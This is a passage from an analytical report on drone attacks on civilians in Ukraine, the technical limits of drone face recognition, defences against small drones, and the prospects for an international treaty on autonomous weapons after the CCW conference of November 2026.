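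Local authorities told the commission that short-range drones had killed more than 200 civilians and injured more than 2,000 in three regions along the river since July 2024. UN human rights monitors, who verify cases separately, counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by such drones across Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks in Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 89% of these casualties. Of the dead, 179 were in the Kherson region, as were 1,481 of the injured, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*.

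The toll then rose. Short-range drones killed 64 civilians along the whole front in May 2026 and 89 in June, the highest monthly number so far, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that people displaced from the front told the monitors they had felt hunted while shopping for food or walking their dogs. Casualties in the Kherson region fell in October, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire, but Russia resumed its attacks when the truce ended, Ukrainian officials said in Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026).

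Most of these deaths are not targeted killings in the strict sense, because the pilots seem to choose people on sight rather than in advance. The pilots have still deliberately killed hundreds of individuals, and they did not need autonomous drones to do it. Haiti's government used piloted drones on a similar scale against gangs, whereas the victims in Kherson are civilians who have only their place of residence in common.

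Kherson also fits Russell's argument about the limits of human pilots. An army with trained drone units, operating within a few kilometres of the city and with no police to fear, has killed hundreds of civilians over many months, not tens of thousands in a day. The small number of pilots is only one reason, since residents also hide and Ukrainian troops bring drones down. But nothing in Kherson suggests that human-piloted drones alone could produce the massacre in the film.

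### Recognising a face from the air

No drone in these cases is known to have used software to identify a specific person. Published research suggests why that is harder than detecting a human being. In 2015 Hwai-Jung Hsu and Kuan-Ta Chen, researchers in Taiwan, tested two commercial face-recognition services on pictures like those a drone takes. The services recognised some faces, but did worse at greater distances and steeper downward camera angles. In 2019 researchers in India published DroneSURF, a set of 200 drone videos of 58 people, and found that existing software performed poorly on it.

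These tests are old, and recognition software has improved enormously since, but part of the difficulty is that software cannot recover detail the camera never captured. A standing adult is about ten times as tall as a face is wide, so a camera that records a whole body 100 pixels high records the face only about 10 pixels wide. The person may also be looking away or wearing a hat, and the drone's movement blurs the picture.

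Detecting any human takes much less information than identifying a particular person. A shape, a gait or a patch of body heat may be enough. Choosing among 58 volunteers is also easier than rejecting every stranger in a city, so even a high score on such a test would not show that a drone could find a particular minister in a crowd. The evidence from the war is about recognising objects, and it better supports the claim that indiscriminate weapons are feasible than the claim that selective ones are.

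### What defences stop

Scharre predicted that countermeasures would appear, and they did, but each stops only some drones. Jamming was the most useful early on because one device can protect everyone near it. But jamming doesn't work against a drone controlled through a cable or one that needs no link to an operator, and it also disrupts the defender's drones and communications.

Nets work no matter how a drone is guided. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian article about the Zaporizhzhia attack, includes a photograph of a piloted Russian drone caught in a net above a road in Druzhkivka, in eastern Ukraine. The net is similar to Scharre's chicken wire. The materials are cheap, but somebody has to put up nets along every road that needs them and repair them after each attack, and they only protect people who stay under them.

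Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, are used mainly against Russia's long-range Shahed drones, not short-range FPV drones. Ukraine began deploying them with human pilots in August 2025, according to a New York Times report reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026). Software-guided versions have since brought down dozens of drones. A Shahed may fly for hours before it arrives, which leaves time to intercept it, and it costs tens of thousands of dollars, compared with a few thousand for an interceptor. An FPV drone launched from a few kilometres away leaves little time to react and costs less than the interceptor.

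Defences, shelter and poor aim together seem to save most people. Kherson's governor said that drones strike his region up to 6,500 times a week (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast*). Four weeks at that rate would mean 26,000 strikes. Even if all 89 civilians killed by short-range drones in June had died in Kherson, there would have been about 290 strikes for each death. The comparison is rough, because the governor's figure is a maximum and many of the strikes presumably hit soldiers, vehicles or empty buildings, but it still casts doubt on a salesman's claim that nothing can stop his product.

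Simple arithmetic supports Russell's objection that a city would need defences nearly everywhere. Suppose a defensive post covers everything within one kilometre, an area of about 3.1 square kilometres. A city of 300 square kilometres would need at least 96 such posts, even with no overlap, and crews would have to staff all of them day and night. A head of government needs one or two, which can move with the motorcade, and guards can cancel a speech or hold it indoors. But an attacker might make many attempts on one leader and need only one success, whereas a city's defenders may save someone with each drone they stop, even if others get through.

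### From the battlefield to peacetime

An attacker in a peaceful city would face weaker defences than one at the front. Few streets have nets or jammers, and most people have never learned to listen for drones. A larger share of drones might therefore reach their targets than in Ukraine, where Bondar puts the figure at 10% to 20% for unguided strikes.

In other ways the war makes such attacks look easier than they would be. Armies have factories, training schools and more drones for the next day. They can lose most of the drones they send and learn from each failure, while an assassin's first failed attempt would alert the police. The war is also no guide to how well a small group could hide a large stockpile, because neither army has to hide that it owns drones.

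Skills learned in the war are nevertheless spreading beyond it. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes how fighters and hobbyists on both sides have spent four years publicly posting videos, technical advice and software, and how experienced drone specialists have begun to lend their skills to other countries and armed groups. Greenwood, who catalogues such attacks around the world, dates the sharp rise in the deliberate killing of civilians with small drones to early 2024. Most of this violence has occurred in wars, with people steering the drones. Jamming and the loss of pilots push armies towards autonomy, but these pressures are much weaker for someone attacking an undefended person in a peaceful city. Such an attacker can already copy the piloted attacks seen in Kherson and does not need to wait for the autonomous technology tested in Zaporizhzhia.

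## Would a treaty prevent it?

Human Rights Watch and other groups have campaigned since 2013 for a treaty against autonomous weapons, and most of their arguments concern soldiers and civilians in war. Assassination is different because killing a politician in peacetime is already murder everywhere, so a treaty could help mainly by making the weapon harder to get.

### Weapons that miss and weapons that find their victim

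In its first letter to Russell, in February 2013, Human Rights Watch raised the possibility that robots would mistake children with toy guns for fighters. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids weapons that by their nature cannot do so, so diplomats already knew this kind of problem when they took up the subject under the CCW in 2014. Russell later called this focus on accidents "a strategic mistake". He fears weapons that hit exactly the people their owners want dead. American and British delegates have argued in Geneva that autonomy would make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. Greater accuracy meets the campaigners' original objection but worsens the danger Russell describes.

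Scharre pointed out that the drones in *Slaughterbots* are fairly discriminate, because they kill their intended victims and few others. A ban on indiscriminate weapons might therefore not cover them, but a ban on every weapon that selects people as targets would.

Governments have already agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, but it may not cover some assassinations. The CCW's group of government experts settled on it in September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the official documents. The description covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. A drone sent to kill a named minister during a scheduled speech might therefore not be covered,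 even if its software has to recognise the minister's face. A drone that waits for days until the minister appears probably would be, because the software then determines the timing. A drone sent to kill any man of fighting age would clearly be covered.

### The chemical weapons precedent

Russell's main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are very low-tech, yet nobody mass-produces them. He gave much of the credit to industry, where a company that receives an order for 500 tons of a sensitive ingredient has to find out who the customer is. The treaty against biological weapons has no such arrangement, which Russell considered a big weakness. He wanted drone manufacturers to check their customers and report large orders in the same way. He also favoured built-in limits, such as software that stops a drone from working outside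 the country where it was sold, though he conceded that people can defeat any such measure.

A few home-made weapons might escape a treaty aimed at mass production, but tens of thousands would not. Russell concedes that small groups may as well use pilots, so such a treaty would cover the case where autonomy matters most.

The history of chemical weapons supports him on quantity but not on assassination. In February 2017, attackers killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a banned nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. A year later, a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman unconnected to him died after coming across the poison. North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia has, and it denies Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the Salisbury attack. Controls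 on industrial quantities do little to stop an assassin who needs a tiny amount of nerve agent, and would do no more to stop one who needs a single drone.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international inspectors later found its air force responsible for further chemical attacks. Russell was therefore too generous in saying that the world "comes down on them extremely hard" when a country such as Syria uses small amounts of chemical weapons.

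### Terrorists, factories and armies

Russell argues that even if terrorists ignore a treaty, it would leave them fewer weapons to buy or steal. Choussat's argument about smuggling strengthens this point, because if a treaty keeps armies from mass-producing autonomous drones, terrorists have nothing to smuggle. But the treaty can do this only if the large producers join.

Drones are harder to control than nerve agents because almost every part has civilian uses. The computers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia were ordinary commercial products. Armies already buy FPV drones by the million, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave piloted drones legal. Large orders would therefore not stand out, and an inspector who found a warehouse full of drones would have little evidence of a violation.

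A drone with the camera and computer to follow a target chosen by its pilot may need only different software to choose the target itself, and a government could install that software later. Russell spent more than a decade on verification for the treaty banning nuclear tests, where seismometers can detect an underground explosion from other continents. A software update leaves no such signal. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code only because nobody had encrypted it.

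Armies also want these weapons. In a paper dated 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States argued for non-binding rules because states could revise them as technology changed and apply them without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In 2022, Russell had objected that the argument about civilians assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties use them more often and against different targets, more civilians could die even if each attack is more accurate.

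Russell also tried to appeal to the great powers' self-interest. In 1966, American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that such weapons would make the United States less safe and gave them up in 1969. Russell hopes governments will one day reason the same way about small autonomous weapons. The comparison has weakened since he made it, because both armies in Ukraine now depend on small drones and have reason to make them more autonomous, while American soldiers did not rely on the biological weapons Nixon gave up.

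### Narrower bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots* however accurate they were, but would let armies keep systems that shoot down missiles. Russell suggested to Crowder a similar partial ban that might leave autonomy legal in submarine warfare and aerial combat, where he saw less danger of mass killing.

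A weapon aimed at objects can still kill people. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three, but it was probably looking for propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people might not have covered it. Such a ban would more clearly cover the quadcopters reportedly sent to attack everything in an area near Bakhmut. The ICRC's distinction is clear in law, but an inspector would find it hard to check, because the same drone might be able to recognise either a truck or a person, depending on its software.

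Size is easier to check. In late 2019, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After making no progress for a while, they began to consider a ban on autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive charge.

Russell, who attended, traced the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had designed a musket ball that exploded inside its victim, and Russian diplomats feared an arms race. They convened a meeting that banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and the ban still holds, at least approximately. A similar limit for autonomous weapons would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so they would have less reason to refuse it.

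Russell thought this limit would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would in effect accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the limit, and a black market would probably emerge. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

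The war in Ukraine adds another difficulty, because a limit loose enough to exempt the drones that armies now buy by the million would also exempt many drones that can kill a person. A stricter limit would cover those drones, but would give up the concession to armies that made the idea attractive.

### Killings outside war

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) applies to armed conflict, including civil wars in states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but not to riots or isolated acts of violence. Killings outside armed conflict fall under other laws, such as human rights law when a government kills a dissident at home in peacetime, or criminal law when a criminal kills a politician. Even a strong CCW protocol would probably not have covered the attack on Maduro in Caracas, and it would cover the Haitian government's drone campaign only if the fighting there counts as an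 armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch's 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* argued that autonomous weapons would spread from war to policing and border control, where they would threaten the right to life and the right to protest peacefully. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that an enormous force of autonomous drones could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. That scenario is far beyond anything in the record so far, but drones that need no pilots would remove one check on a dictator, which is that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

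The chemical weapons precedent is less helpful for preventing domestic use. As Russell noted, that treaty forbids the use of irritant and anaesthetic chemicals in war, though many countries allow them in policing. A drone treaty with a similar exception could leave governments free to use weapons banned in war against their own citizens.

A drone treaty could help against private killers if, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required its members to write its prohibitions into their own criminal law. Police could then arrest someone for building an autonomous weapon, before any attack. The gain would be small in countries that already punish bomb-making, and the treaty would not affect an assassin who flew the drone himself.

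### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November 2026. On 21 November, delegates announced a deal that contained no commitment to negotiate a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin that year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) that the previous review conference had also failed to start negotiations.

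Under the decision, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞, which consulted the final document posted by the UN's disarmament office, reports that the instrument is to set out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. Members have not decided whether it will be binding. The experts will report to the members' annual meeting in 2028 and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

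This goes a little further than before. A UN (2025) document records the previous mandate, under which the experts were to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". They will now draft the instrument itself, with ten days of meetings a year. The decision falls between several rival proposals:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
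| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

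Russia resisted most openly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that it objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks went ahead informally. She also cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules too. 日本時事新聞 found no public record of what Japan's delegates said at the conference, although in 2024 the Japanese government had preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. France proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

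*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about 2:00 the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. The official outcome only partly supports this, because the United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text and got neither. Løvold also says the instrument has "no clear content", which is too harsh, since the mandate sets its subject and the conference endorsed the experts' earlier elements. But he is right that its legal status is unsettled and that one objection could block a binding protocol in 2028.

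The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the official outcome does not contain one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A chair has an interest in presenting a weak compromise as progress, but the decision does let the experts draft an instrument, which is more than they could do before.

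Many states support binding rules, but the exact number is uncertain. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, the group published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference took no vote on the question, so the figure of 98 depends on how the group read each government's position and may include some governments that were only open to the idea.

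Votes in the UN General Assembly are firmer evidence of support, but for a weaker commitment. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The committee did not specify a binding treaty, so we can't assume that all 163 states in favour support one. The previous year's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6 and referred only to "future negotiations".

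### Treaties without the great powers

Supporters of a treaty could pursue one outside the CCW. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, saw a risk of a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. Russell had expected the effort to move to the General Assembly, which does not need unanimity. The Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after a body that required consensus had failed to. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines came about outside the UN, through a movement started by six organisations.

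A new forum could write rules for police as well as armies, which would close part of the gap left by the CCW. But those rules, like a CCW protocol, would bind only the states that joined. Russia and the United States could therefore stay out and keep producing autonomous drones, and the smuggling route that Choussat describes would remain open. States that join may also withdraw later, as several European countries recently did from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.
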